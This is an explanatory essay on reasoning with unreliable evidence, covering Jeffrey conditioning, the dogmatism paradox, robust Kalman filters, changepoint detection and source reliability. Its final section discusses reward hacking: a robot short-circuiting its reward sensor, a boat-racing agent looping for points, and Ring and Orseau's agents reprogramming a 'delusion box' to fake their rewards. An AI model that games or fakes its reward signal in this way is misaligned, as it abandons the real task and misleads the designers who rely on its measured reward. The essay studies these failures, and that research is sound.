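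P(red | looks red) = 0.4775 / 0.55 ≈ 0.87

The ball's red appearance also raises the probability that the lamp is red from 10% to 18%, because a ball is twice as likely to look red under a red lamp as under a white one. If the agent then learns that the lamp was red, the ball's appearance is no longer evidence of its color, and the agent's confidence that the ball is red should fall to 0.5, the share of balls that are red.

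A second agent does not record how the ball looked. It raises its probability for "the ball is red" to 0.87 and still treats the colour and the lamp as independent, as they were before the observation. The table compares the two agents.

| Lamp and ball | Agent that recorded "it looked red" | Agent that updated on the colour |
|---|---|---|
| White lamp, red ball | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| White lamp, other ball | 4.1% | 11.9% |
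| Red lamp, red ball | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Red lamp, other ball | 9.1% | 1.3% |

Both agents are 87% sure that the ball is red, so asking them only about the ball would not reveal how they differ. When they learn that the lamp was red, only the last two rows remain possible. The first agent gives these rows equal weight, so its confidence falls to 50%. The second weights them 8.7 to 1.3, so it is still 87% sure. An agent that had become certain of the colour would also stay certain, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1.

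### Jeffrey's rule and Weisberg's objection

The second agent followed a well-known rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey noticed that an experience can change someone's beliefs without making them certain of anything. After a brief look at a patch of colour in poor light, a person might think it twice as likely to be green as blue. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be a partition, meaning a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the experience changes their probabilities to ω₁, ω₂ and so on, Jeffrey's rule gives any proposition p the new probability

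P_new(p) = Σᵢ P_old(p | eᵢ) × ωᵢ

For the second agent the partition is "red" and "not red", with new probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13.

The rule leaves every conditional probability P(p | eᵢ) unchanged, which philosophers call rigidity. Before the agent looks, the probability of a red lamp is 10% whether or not the ball is red. Rigidity keeps it at 10% in both cases, so the ball's colour and the lamp's remain independent after the agent looks, and learning about the lamp cannot change the probability that the ball is red, whether that probability is 0.87 or some other number. In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg argued from this that neither Jeffrey's rule nor ordinary Bayesian updating allows later evidence to undercut a belief that came directly from experience.

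Several philosophers have replied that Weisberg chose the wrong partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, says that rigidity plainly fails for Weisberg's partition. It does fail in the table, where the probability of a red lamp given a ball of another colour rises from 10% to 69% for the agent that recorded the look. If we instead use the table's four rows as the partition and take the new probabilities from the first agent's column, Jeffrey's rule gives 50% once the agent learns about the lamp. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also defends the rule by choosing a different partition.

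Franz Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, explains why the coarse partition goes wrong. Using only "red" and "not red" amounts to assuming that the agent has no idea what changed its mind. As far as it can tell, the cause could have been vision, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so the agent has no reason to think that the lighting matters.

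These replies seem to preserve the formula, but the agent still has to do the hard part, which is finding the four new probabilities. Jeffrey's rule does not supply them. In this example, they came from applying Bayes' rule to "it looked red", using a model of how lamps affect appearances. Franz Huber accepts that the agent must have these numbers before it can use Jeffrey's rule, and that Weisberg's case may limit where the rule applies.

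Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, proposes a new rule instead. It treats what an experience teaches as dependent on a background theory. If the lighting is normal, the agent's evidence is that a cube is red, and if the lighting is a trick, the agent has no evidence about the colour. The agent updates separately within each theory tᵢ on the evidence eᵢ that it would then have:

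P_new(p) = Σᵢ P_old(p | tᵢ and eᵢ) × P_old(tᵢ)

In Gallow's example, the cube is equally likely to be red or green, and the lighting is normal with probability 0.9. When the cube looks red, the probability that it is red rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The probability goes back to 0.5 if the agent learns that the lighting was a trick.

The agent should not simply update on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That would cut its confidence in normal lighting from 90% to 82%, and a cube that looked green would cut it by the same amount. A bookmaker could charge the agent $99 for a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 after the agent has looked, so the agent would lose $9 whatever it saw.

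Gallow's first rule never changes the probability of trick lighting. This is correct if the trick light is as likely to make the cube look green as red, but wrong in the case of the red lamp, where the probability of trick lighting should rise to 18%. Gallow therefore extends the rule so that an experience can also raise or lower the probability of the background theories. According to Franz Huber, both versions are special cases of Jeffrey's rule with a finer partition.

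### What an agent should store

An agent that may later have to stop trusting evidence it has accepted should store its observations, and the conditions under which it made them, separately from its conclusions. For example, "The ball looked red in the workshop at three o'clock" is a better record than "The ball is red".

With such records, an agent can detect a fault that nobody has reported. Suppose it looks at five balls under the same lamp and all five look red. The probability that the lamp is red is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵), or 78%, and the probability that any particular ball is red falls from 87% to 60%. An agent that had saved only "87% red" after each look would still be 87% sure that each ball was red.

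The agent should treat the undercutting evidence the same way. If a caretaker who is right 95% of the time says that the lamp was red, the agent's confidence in a single red-looking ball should fall to 59%, not 50%. If the agent later learns that the caretaker meant a different room, its confidence should return to 87%. It can make this correction only if it stored "the caretaker said the lamp was red" rather than "the lamp was red".

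How an agent learned something can matter even when the information is certainly true. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) imagines two people who each toss a coin, and an observer who learns that at least one coin landed heads. If the observer reads on a sign that the coins did not both land tails, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If the observer sees one of the coins land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2. The two cases look the same in a record that contains only "at least one landed heads".

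An agent that follows Gallow's first rule and discards its evidence after each update may reach different beliefs depending on the order of its experiences. To avoid this, Gallow proposes that the agent keep its initial probabilities and all its evidence, and calculate its current beliefs from those.

Storing every observation may take too much memory. An agent can instead group observations by the faults they might share and store a summary of each group. For example, if it keeps a count and a total for each thermometer on each day, it can later remove one thermometer's readings for one day from its average, which it couldn't do if it had kept only a single running average. Grouping helps only with faults that affect whole groups.

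An agent can have reason to doubt even its record of how things looked. Gallow imagines that someone has secretly given the observer a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things look to her. Evidence of the drug undercuts "it looked red", and recording "it seemed to look red" instead would raise the same problem at the next level. Gallow allows that this regress may end at some level that nothing can undercut. The more pressing concern for a practical agent is that its records can be damaged or altered, so it also needs to assign some probability to that.

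### The dogmatism paradox

An agent with good records might still think it was entitled to ignore evidence against what it already knows. Saul Kripke devised an argument for this conclusion, which Gilbert Harman discussed in print in 1973. Applied to the ball, and following the steps that Sharon and Spectre set out, it runs:

1. The agent knows that the ball is red.
2. It knows that if the ball is red, any evidence to the contrary is misleading, because that evidence supports something false.
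3. An agent that properly deduces something from what it knows also knows the thing it deduces. (Philosophers call this principle closure.)
4. So the agent knows that any evidence against the ball's being red is misleading.
5. The agent now receives such evidence.
6. So it knows that this evidence is misleading, and may disregard it.

Harman accepted the deduction up to step 4 but denied that the agent can still rely on step 4 once the evidence arrives, because "getting that further evidence can change what I know". The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the agent still knows the ball is red after step 5. If the new evidence is weak, the agent may still know this and can reasonably call the evidence misleading. If the evidence is strong, the agent no longer knows the colour, so it cannot deduce that the evidence is misleading.

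Sharon and Spectre object that Harman's account deals only with what happens after the evidence arrives. Before then, it still lets the agent know that all contrary evidence is misleading, and they find it implausible that anyone could learn so much just by knowing the colour of a ball. Kripke similarly complained that he had been discussing a resolution made in advance to ignore any contrary evidence.

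Roy Sorensen defended Harman's approach with the example of a driver who remembers parking in the school lot. The driver can deduce that if a reliable friend, Doug, reports that the car isn't there, Doug's report is misleading. Sorensen calls this conditional "junk knowledge" because the driver should give it up on hearing such a report instead of using it to dismiss Doug.

Probabilities show why it is junk. Suppose the driver is 99% sure that the car is there, and Doug's reports are right 99% of the time. The claim "either Doug won't report the car missing, or his report will be wrong" is then 99% likely to be true, mostly because Doug probably won't report the car missing. If he does, the probability that he is wrong is only 50%.

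Sharon and Spectre reply that Sorensen's example is special, since Doug can't report to the driver without the driver hearing about it. In a case they take from John Hawthorne, a football fan learns from *The Times* that Manchester United won. Unknown to the fan, *The Guardian* has printed a different result. The fan can deduce that *The Guardian* either reported the win or made a mistake, but people hesitate to say that the fan knows this. Sharon and Spectre think the problem is closure itself.

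An agent that works with probabilities can avoid the practical danger without settling that dispute about what counts as knowledge. The fan should be confident that the other paper agrees, but should not be confident that, if it disagrees, it is wrong. The agent also has no reason to decide in advance to ignore contrary evidence, because, by Good's theorem, an ideal agent never expects to lose by using free evidence. The exception is an agent that gives everything it knows a probability of exactly 1. It would be certain that any contrary report was misleading, and the paradox's conclusion would be true of it.

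### When every observation is corrupted

To learn that the lamp was red, the agent had to trust some other observation. In the extreme case, the agent concludes from its observations that all of them are corrupted.

Sean Carroll discussed such a case in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). In some models of the universe, random motions of particles occasionally assemble a conscious brain with a full set of false memories, and over time these brains vastly outnumber observers who evolved. A physicist who accepts such a model should conclude that they are probably one of these brains. If so, their memories of telescopes and textbooks arose by chance and are no guide to the universe, so they have lost their reason for accepting the model. Carroll calls such models cognitively unstable, meaning they cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

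Pollock gives an everyday example with the same structure. Robert says the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so the elephant probably is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, so anyone who accepts this conclusion loses the reason for it. Pollock thinks one should withhold belief in the conclusion but keep the premises, including that Robert said the elephant looks pink. He criticises some systems of logic in which one self-defeating argument like this would discredit unrelated arguments.

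Neither argument shows that the troubling conclusion is false. There may well be a pink elephant beside Robert. Likewise, all of an agent's observations could be corrupted even though the agent could never have good evidence that they are.

How observations affect the probability of this hypothesis depends on what it predicts. If corrupted readings could fall anywhere in a 100-degree range, twenty thermometer readings within a degree of each other would be almost impossible, so such readings would count heavily against it. But Carroll considers brains whose experiences exactly match those of ordinary observers, so observations do not change the prior probability of that hypothesis.

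The prior therefore matters. If an agent thought there was a 30% chance that what it saw had no connection with the world, and that balls would look red equally often either way, it would be 76% sure that a red-looking ball was red, instead of 87%. Carroll recommends a prior of zero, or nearly zero, for cognitively unstable theories. A very low prior seems reasonable, since an agent that took such a theory seriously would have no way to investigate it. But the instability argument doesn't establish how low the prior should be, and a prior of exactly zero would be dogmatic.

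The argument also doesn't rule out narrower doubts. An agent can have excellent evidence that every reading from one thermometer is corrupted, or even that most of its own observations are, as long as that evidence doesn't depend on the observations it discredits.

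## Telling a faulty reading from a change in the world

When a thermometer jumps from 20 °C to 26 °C, an agent often can't tell from one reading whether the instrument failed or the room warmed up, but the next few readings may make it clear. A return to 20 °C suggests a fault or a passing event, while more readings near 26 °C suggest a lasting change. The order of the readings therefore matters. If three of ten readings are near 26 °C, the median is the same whether those three are scattered or come last, but the agent should suspect that the room is now warmer only if they come last.

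### What a second reading adds

Suppose a working thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of one degree, and a change could bring the room to any temperature in a 100-degree range. If the room changed just before the reading of 26 °C, the next reading should be near 26 °C too. Both readings contain noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 degrees, and the probability density of the second reading at 26 °C is 1/√(4π), or about 0.28 per degree. If the thermometer has instead broken and shows a random value from the 100-degree range each time, that density is 0.01 per degree. A second reading of 26 °C therefore favours a change in the room over a broken thermometer by a factor of about 28.

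Suppose one thermometer reading in 1,000 is faulty and the room changes before one reading in 10,000. After the first odd reading, the odds are 1 to 10 that the room changed rather than that the reading was faulty. A matching second reading raises the odds of a change to 2.8 to 1 if a broken thermometer stays broken. If each fault affects only one reading, a second fault in a row has a 1-in-1,000 chance, and the odds rise to about 2,800 to 1.

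A stuck sensor also repeats its reading, so the factor of 28 no longer applies. An exact repeat can even be evidence against a change, because a working thermometer's readings scatter. On a display with steps of a tenth of a degree, two successive readings from a changed room match only about 3% of the time, while those from a frozen display always match, so an exact repeat favours the frozen display by about 35 to 1. After a sudden offset fault of six degrees, the readings scatter around 26 °C just as they would in a warmer room, so the odds stay at 1 to 10 however many readings agree.

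### A filter that locks itself out

Engineers often track a changing quantity with a Kalman filter, a program that keeps an estimate and a variance measuring the estimate's uncertainty. At each step the filter predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and moves its estimate part of the way toward that reading. If the prediction has variance P and the sensor has variance R, the estimate moves a fraction P/(P + R) of the way.

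Suppose an engineer adds a rule to reject any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If P and R are both 1, the limit is 3√2, or 4.24. The true value then jumps by 6 and stays there. The filter rejects the first reading after the jump, which is reasonable, since it could be a fault. But the rejection leaves the estimate where it was, so the next reading is also 6 away. If P stays fixed at 1, the filter rejects that reading and every later one. (This ignores sensor noise. With noise, about one reading in 25 would happen to fall inside the limit, but after a jump of 12 practically none would.)

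The remedy is to let the filter's uncertainty grow while it has no accepted readings. The table shows a filter that adds 0.5 to its variance at each step.

| Steps after the first rejection | Prediction variance | Rejection limit | Reading 6 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.24 | rejected |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.74 | rejected |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.20 | rejected |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.61 | rejected |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.00 | accepted |

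After four more steps, the filter accepts a reading again and moves three-quarters of the way to it, leaving an error of 1.5. A standard Kalman filter already adds variance this way to allow for movement between readings. The danger is greatest in simplified versions that fix the variance in advance to save computation.

When the variance grows by a fixed amount at each step, recovery from a large jump is slow, because the number of steps needed increases with the square of the jump. This filter needs 28 steps to recover from a jump of 12 and 796 to recover from a jump of 60. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (Shankar, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) observes that a single rejection can set off a cascade of further ones, and proposes doubling the variance after each rejection. With both the doubling and the usual addition of 0.5, this filter would recover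 from a jump of 6 in two steps and from a jump of 60 in nine.

Faster recovery also makes the filter more likely to accept faulty readings. If three stray readings in a row fell at the same distant place, the filter would now accept the third. Shankar and colleagues warn that a filter whose variance grows too fast may then accept later outliers and reject sound readings.

The method was tested on the recorded movements of four animals. For a polar bear, a seal and a blue whale, whose positions came from a satellite system prone to wild errors, it reduced the squared forecast error by 55%, 30% and 33% compared with an ordinary Kalman filter. For a feral cat with an accurate GPS collar, it increased the error by 70%. The test portions of the tracks were short, at 8 to 28 positions each, so the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern is expected, since rejecting readings can make forecasts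 worse when few of the readings are bad.

### Filters that allow for both faults and jumps

A filter can avoid being locked out if it never rejects a reading completely. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, multiply the weight of a reading at distance r from its prediction by

1/(1 + r²/c²)

where c sets how quickly trust falls off. With c = 3, the filter from the example would reduce its error after the jump of 6 to 5.0, 3.7, 2.3 and 1.2 over four readings. A single reading 60 away would move it by only 0.15, whereas it would move an ordinary Kalman filter by 30. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that the influence of any one reading is bounded. In 500 simulated tracks of a moving object for each of two kinds of bad data, their filter followed the object well and ran as fast as the ordinary one. Two earlier robust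 filters each failed on at least one kind and took up to 3.7 and 5.3 times as long.

Their filter attributes every surprising reading to the sensor, however, and they list sudden shocks to the tracked quantity among the cases it does not handle. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2025) extends the filter to account for both sensor errors and shocks to the tracked quantity. The filter in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (Yang and Boyd, 2025) instead chooses an estimate by penalizing its distance from both the prediction and the reading. Each penalty grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold, and linearly beyond it.

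If the prediction and the reading are far apart and equally precise, the filter treats the gap as a change when the prediction has the lower threshold, and as a fault when the reading does. One reading isn't enough to tell which threshold should be lower, so Yang and Boyd chose the pair of thresholds that best predicted each next reading in past data. They simulated a vehicle and a chain of three chemical reactors. In both, 10% of readings had very large errors and 10% of the forces acting on the system were unusually strong. The table gives the typical error of each filter's estimates.

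| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| Duran-Martin and colleagues | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Exact solution with the same penalties | 3.15 | 1.56 |
| Yang and Boyd, two passes | 3.19 | 1.25 |

Allowing for shocks as well as bad readings helped in both systems. But when Yang and Boyd removed the outliers, their filter's error was 7% higher than the ordinary filter's for the vehicle and 15% higher for the reactors.

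### How long to wait before declaring a change

The same problem arises when a change detector divides a series into stretches with a constant level. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, discuss a probe that engineers lower into a borehole to measure the rock. Its readings jump when it enters a new layer, but it also malfunctions for short periods and gives very low values. Most analyses had used data with these values already removed, but a drill operator who needs to know about a new layer at once can't remove them first.

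Fearnhead and Rigaill's method finds changes by minimising a total penalty. Each reading adds its squared distance from the level of its stretch, up to a maximum of K, and each change adds a fixed β. Merging a short run of odd readings into the neighbouring stretch removes a penalty of β and adds at most K per reading, so the detector never declares a change for a run of β/K readings or fewer. With K = 9 and β = 45, it treats up to five odd readings as outliers, while a longer run can count as a change. Without the maximum, a single reading that is extreme enough would always get its own stretch.

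The detector will miss any rock layer that is too thin, and it will classify a long enough malfunction as a rock layer. An agent using such a rule needs to know from some other source that faults are usually shorter than the changes it cares about.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, worked out how quickly any detector can respond when each reading is corrupted independently with probability up to ε. Some changes are too small to detect at all. In the earlier example, 10% corruption could permanently hide a difference of 0.28 degrees between two rooms, and it can also hide a change of that size in one room. For moderate changes above this limit, the delay is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the size of the change, so a change twice as large takes a quarter as many readings to detect.

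For very large jumps, the delay stops shrinking. The reason is that faults alone could produce m distant readings in a row with probability of about εᵐ. An agent that wants a false-alarm probability below α must therefore wait for roughly

m = log(1/α) / log(1/ε)

readings. With ε = 5% and α at one in a million, that is about five readings, whether the room has warmed by 20 degrees or 2,000. This argument also shows why the independence of faults matters so much. If one loose wire can produce all five readings, their joint probability is close to ε rather than ε⁵, and waiting gains the agent very little.

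An agent may not need to find every change to predict well. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (2024) compares several methods on simulated curves made of separate pieces. The one with the best predictions detected far fewer changes than there were, while another found about the right number but predicted less well. The paper also tests methods on hourly electricity demand around a Covid lockdown in March 2020. One detector resets, forgetting its past data, whenever it finds a change. Before the lockdown it reset about twice a day, probably because demand rises and falls daily. It did not reset when the lockdown came, and it was slow to adapt. A method that can also forget gradually had the lowest error over the whole data set.

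### How people treat oddities and changes

People can adjust to the two situations in opposite ways. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), 39 people played a game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball at a time. Before each shot, players placed a shield on the circle where they expected the ball to land.

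In one condition, the cannon kept the same aim except on about 14% of shots, when it turned to a random new direction. A ball far from the shield was therefore a good sign that the aim had changed. In the other condition, the aim drifted slowly, and about 14% of balls landed at a random point on the circle, so a distant ball was almost no help in predicting where the next one would land. Each person played 240 rounds of each condition.

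Nassar and colleagues measured the learning rate, which is how far the player moved the shield after each shot, as a fraction of the distance between shield and ball. A rate of 1 means moving the shield all the way to the last ball, and a rate of 0 means ignoring that ball. An ideal player's rate should rise toward 1 after a very surprising ball in the first condition and fall toward 0 in the second. The players' rates moved in these directions but varied a lot between people and from shot to shot. Averaged over both conditions, surprise had no reliable effect on learning because the two opposite effects cancelled out.

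The players also wore electrodes. A brain response called the P300, about 300 to 700 milliseconds after the ball appeared, was larger after surprising balls in both conditions. A larger response went with more learning when the aim could jump and less learning when balls could stray. This correlation suggests that the brain first registers surprise and later works out what to do about it. An earlier brain-imaging experiment by d'Acremont and Bossaerts also found that people learned less from outliers. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* describes a later experiment of the same kind. People again moved further after extreme errors when the source could change, and the difference was largest among those who predicted best.

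Nassar and colleagues explained each version to the players and let them practise with the cannon in view. The experiment therefore shows that people can use knowledge of how surprises arise, but not that they can work this out for themselves, as an agent with an unfamiliar sensor would have to.

### When distrust confirms itself

An agent can learn how reliable a source is by checking its reports against the facts once they are known. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose results one can eventually compare with the outcome. When no outcome is available, the agent may instead check whether the reports fit what it already believes. This is sensible up to a point, since a source that reports unlikely things is more likely to be unreliable. But if the agent's belief is wrong, a reliable source will look unreliable to it.

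Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a claim that is in fact false. It thinks a source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning it answers at random. The source reports that the claim is false. Given the agent's beliefs, a good source is much less likely to report this than a useless one, so the probability the agent assigns to the source being good falls from 50% to 18%. Its belief in the claim falls only to 97.7%.

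How an agent responds to further reports depends on what it remembers. A full Bayesian keeps a probability for each combination of claim and source, including "the claim is false and the source is good". A simpler agent keeps one number for the claim and one for the source, and treats them as independent when the next report arrives. The table shows how sure each agent is of the claim after a run of independent reports that the claim is false.

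| Reports against the claim | Full Bayesian | Agent with two separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 22% | 96.6% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 96.6% |

The full Bayesian agent changes its mind because a useless source would rarely give the same answer ten times. The simpler agent judges each report separately against its current belief. Each contrary report lowers its trust in the source, so the next one has less effect, and its belief never falls below about 96.6%. The filter that rejects every reading after a jump fails in the same way.

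Even a full Bayesian can learn from a source's consistency only by assuming that a useless source would answer at random. If the source might instead deny the claim every time, whatever the truth, its repeated denials are no more informative than the constant reading of a stuck sensor.

Misjudging a source is less harmful if the misjudgement stays fixed. An agent that always treats a 90% reliable source as 60% reliable needs 12 more reports against a claim than for it before it changes its mind, compared with three if it judged the source correctly. It learns more slowly but still reaches the correct belief. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) describes simulations of agents that were ideal except that they didn't know how good their evidence was, and compares judging the evidence by outcomes with judging it by expectations. The simulations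 included conditions in which agents reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging their evidence, and others in which no strategy helped.

The agent can break the circle by checking the source's answers to other questions. If the source first gets ten of these right, the odds that it is good rather than useless rise by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Three reports against the claim would then lower the agent's belief in the claim from 99% to about 15%. The check works only if the source is as reliable on the disputed question as on the ones the agent can verify.

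Mistrust can also divide a community. The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall simulated scientists choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that was slightly better. Only those who favoured the new treatment tried it and produced results. Each scientist gave less weight to a colleague's results the more their beliefs differed, and ignored the results if the difference was too large. Some communities split permanently into a group that adopted the better treatment and a group that ignored the first group's results and produced none of its own. The more strongly the scientists discounted one another's results, the fewer ended up with the right belief, even though they all wanted to find the better treatment and nobody reported false data.

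### Whether it helps to favour coherent evidence

Scientists seem to judge evidence partly by how well it fits with what else they know, as they did when a measurement suggested that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. In *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, Justin and Trpin tested when judging evidence this way helps. Their simulated agents had to learn the probabilities of four connected events: clouds, rain, a running sprinkler and wet grass. The agents already knew which events affected which.

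At each of 50 steps, an agent received 100 observations and calculated new probabilities. An ordinary agent always adopted them. A coherence-seeking agent found the most probable combination of events, such as clouds, rain, wet grass and no sprinkler, and measured how well its parts fit together. It adopted the new probabilities only if this combination was more coherent than the one it had previously thought most probable.

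When the errors were random, the filter helped if 25–30% of the data were wrong, even for agents that started with inaccurate beliefs. It could also help at lower noise levels if an agent's starting beliefs were accurate. With little noise and inaccurate starting beliefs, the filter did harm because the agent kept rejecting data that would have corrected it. Justin and Trpin point out that the filter helped by slowing the agent down. Noise still affected the coherence-seeking agent's beliefs, but more gradually, so part of its advantage came from stopping the simulation after 50 steps.

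The filter did harm in every case where the errors were systematic. In these cases, some of the data came from a false account of the world, such as a sprinkler manufacturer's account that understated the effect of rain on the grass. Such data can be more consistent than true data. The agent then adopted the false account and began to reject true observations. In one run, an agent that started close to the truth moved steadily away from it.

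Favouring coherent evidence therefore seems worthwhile only when errors are random and either the errors are very common or the agent's beliefs are already accurate. Justin and Trpin accept that an agent often can't tell whether it is in this position, but they think there are clues, such as a scientific consensus, which may indicate accurate starting beliefs, or industry funding, which may indicate systematic bias. The ordinary agent in their comparison took all its data at face value, although up to 30% were wrong. They didn't include an agent that had the noise in its model. Such an agent could discount the data without checking whether they fit its beliefs, and it might do better than both of the agents they compared.

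## Agents that act on a corrupted reward signal

An agent that chooses its actions by its readings can end up seeking out faulty sensors, even if its goals had nothing to do with causing the faults. Suppose it can stand in any of 1,000 places. In 999 of them a working sensor shows some value below 1, and in the last a broken sensor always shows 1. An agent that moves at random gets about one reading in a thousand from the broken sensor, but one that looks for the highest reading will spend all its time there.

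In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high total reward, a number that its designers want to reflect how well it does its task. The true reward is the latent quantity, and the agent sees only the observed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. A robot that maximises observed reward will stay in the shower and do no housework. The paper also cites a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy but lost every race.

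### Agents that can rewrite their inputs

The shower robot comes across an existing fault by accident, whereas the agents in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) can create one. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent can program the box to replace the incoming observation with any other. They compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they value.

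The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

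A goal-seeking agent that can control its own observations shows itself the shortest series that counts as reaching its goal. A prediction-seeking agent shows itself something easy to predict. A jammed thermometer makes any predictor's task easier, so a predictor that can act has a reason to jam it. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It has little use for observations it has made up, because they contain no information about the outside world.

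Ring and Orseau argue for these claims without fully proving them, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows how its environment works. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, but it would be poorly suited to housework because it would clean a house only if it learned something by doing so.

### True reward, observed reward and corruption

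Everitt and colleagues put the problem in a form that allows proofs, which they call a corrupt reward Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, such as "in the shower" or "in the kitchen", and the agent's actions move it between them. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function Cₛ, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

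The corruption function Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged in a sound state but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the corruption function never changes, so if the agent returns to the shower, it observes the same false reward.

An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for its world. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, its performance can be measured by its highest regret across the worlds it might face.

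### The mirrored world

If corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in every world. The proof pairs each world with a mirrored one, in which true rewards are reversed and the corruption reverses them back:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirrored world is C⁻ₛ(1 − R(s)) = Cₛ(R(s)), the same as in the original. Each history of states, actions and observed rewards therefore has the same probability in both worlds, and the agent behaves the same way in both.

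Suppose the agent collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. In the mirrored world it collects t − G. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original world and m the least. The agent's regret in the original world is M − G. In the mirrored world the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

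M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Everitt and colleagues call this result a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 in the kitchen. In one world, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.7 in the kitchen. In the mirror world, they are 1 in the shower and 0.3 in the kitchen. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 70 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. These regrets are reversed for a robot that stays in the kitchen. Splitting its time equally gives the robot a regret of 35 in both worlds, which is the lowest regret it can guarantee across this pair.

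The mirrored world requires a lot of corruption. Any state that is uncorrupted in the original world is corrupt in the mirrored one, unless its true reward is exactly one half. A limit on the number of corrupt states can therefore rule out the mirrored world.

### Why a Bayesian agent can still fail

Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is in the laboratory again, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed rewards are never far from true ones, but the shower and boat race examples both violate that assumption.

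The negative result is stronger because it holds even in an easy world, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least one half.

Even then, two Bayesian agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises expected observed reward, so it goes to the shower. The other maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. It has no incentive to deceive itself, but it can still fail even if only two states are corrupt.

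Suppose there are 100 risky states, with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the second agent settles on the one it thinks best, perhaps the state with an observed reward of 0.97 because it distrusts the highest readings. Its hypotheses include a world with the same observed rewards in which that state's true reward is 0.01 and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1. In that world the agent loses 0.99 per step forever. With n risky states the loss is 1 − 1/n per step. The loss occurs because the agent can check a state's reward only by going there and reading the same sensor. Its model is not misspecified, since the true world is among its hypotheses.

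This result describes the worst case. If the agent's prior correctly describes how often such worlds occur, no other agent can earn more true reward on average. But an agent can rarely justify such a prior, and corrupt states are especially dangerous when the agent prefers them, as in the shower and lagoon examples.

### Feedback from other states

The agent can do much better if it can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They assume that whether a report is corrupted depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. Under that assumption, a short circuit in the shower can't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen.

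The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. One safe state is enough because its report can be trusted. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote. At most q states are corrupt, so more than q of the reports are correct, and those all agree. If up to two states may be corrupt, for example, the agent needs reports from at least five.

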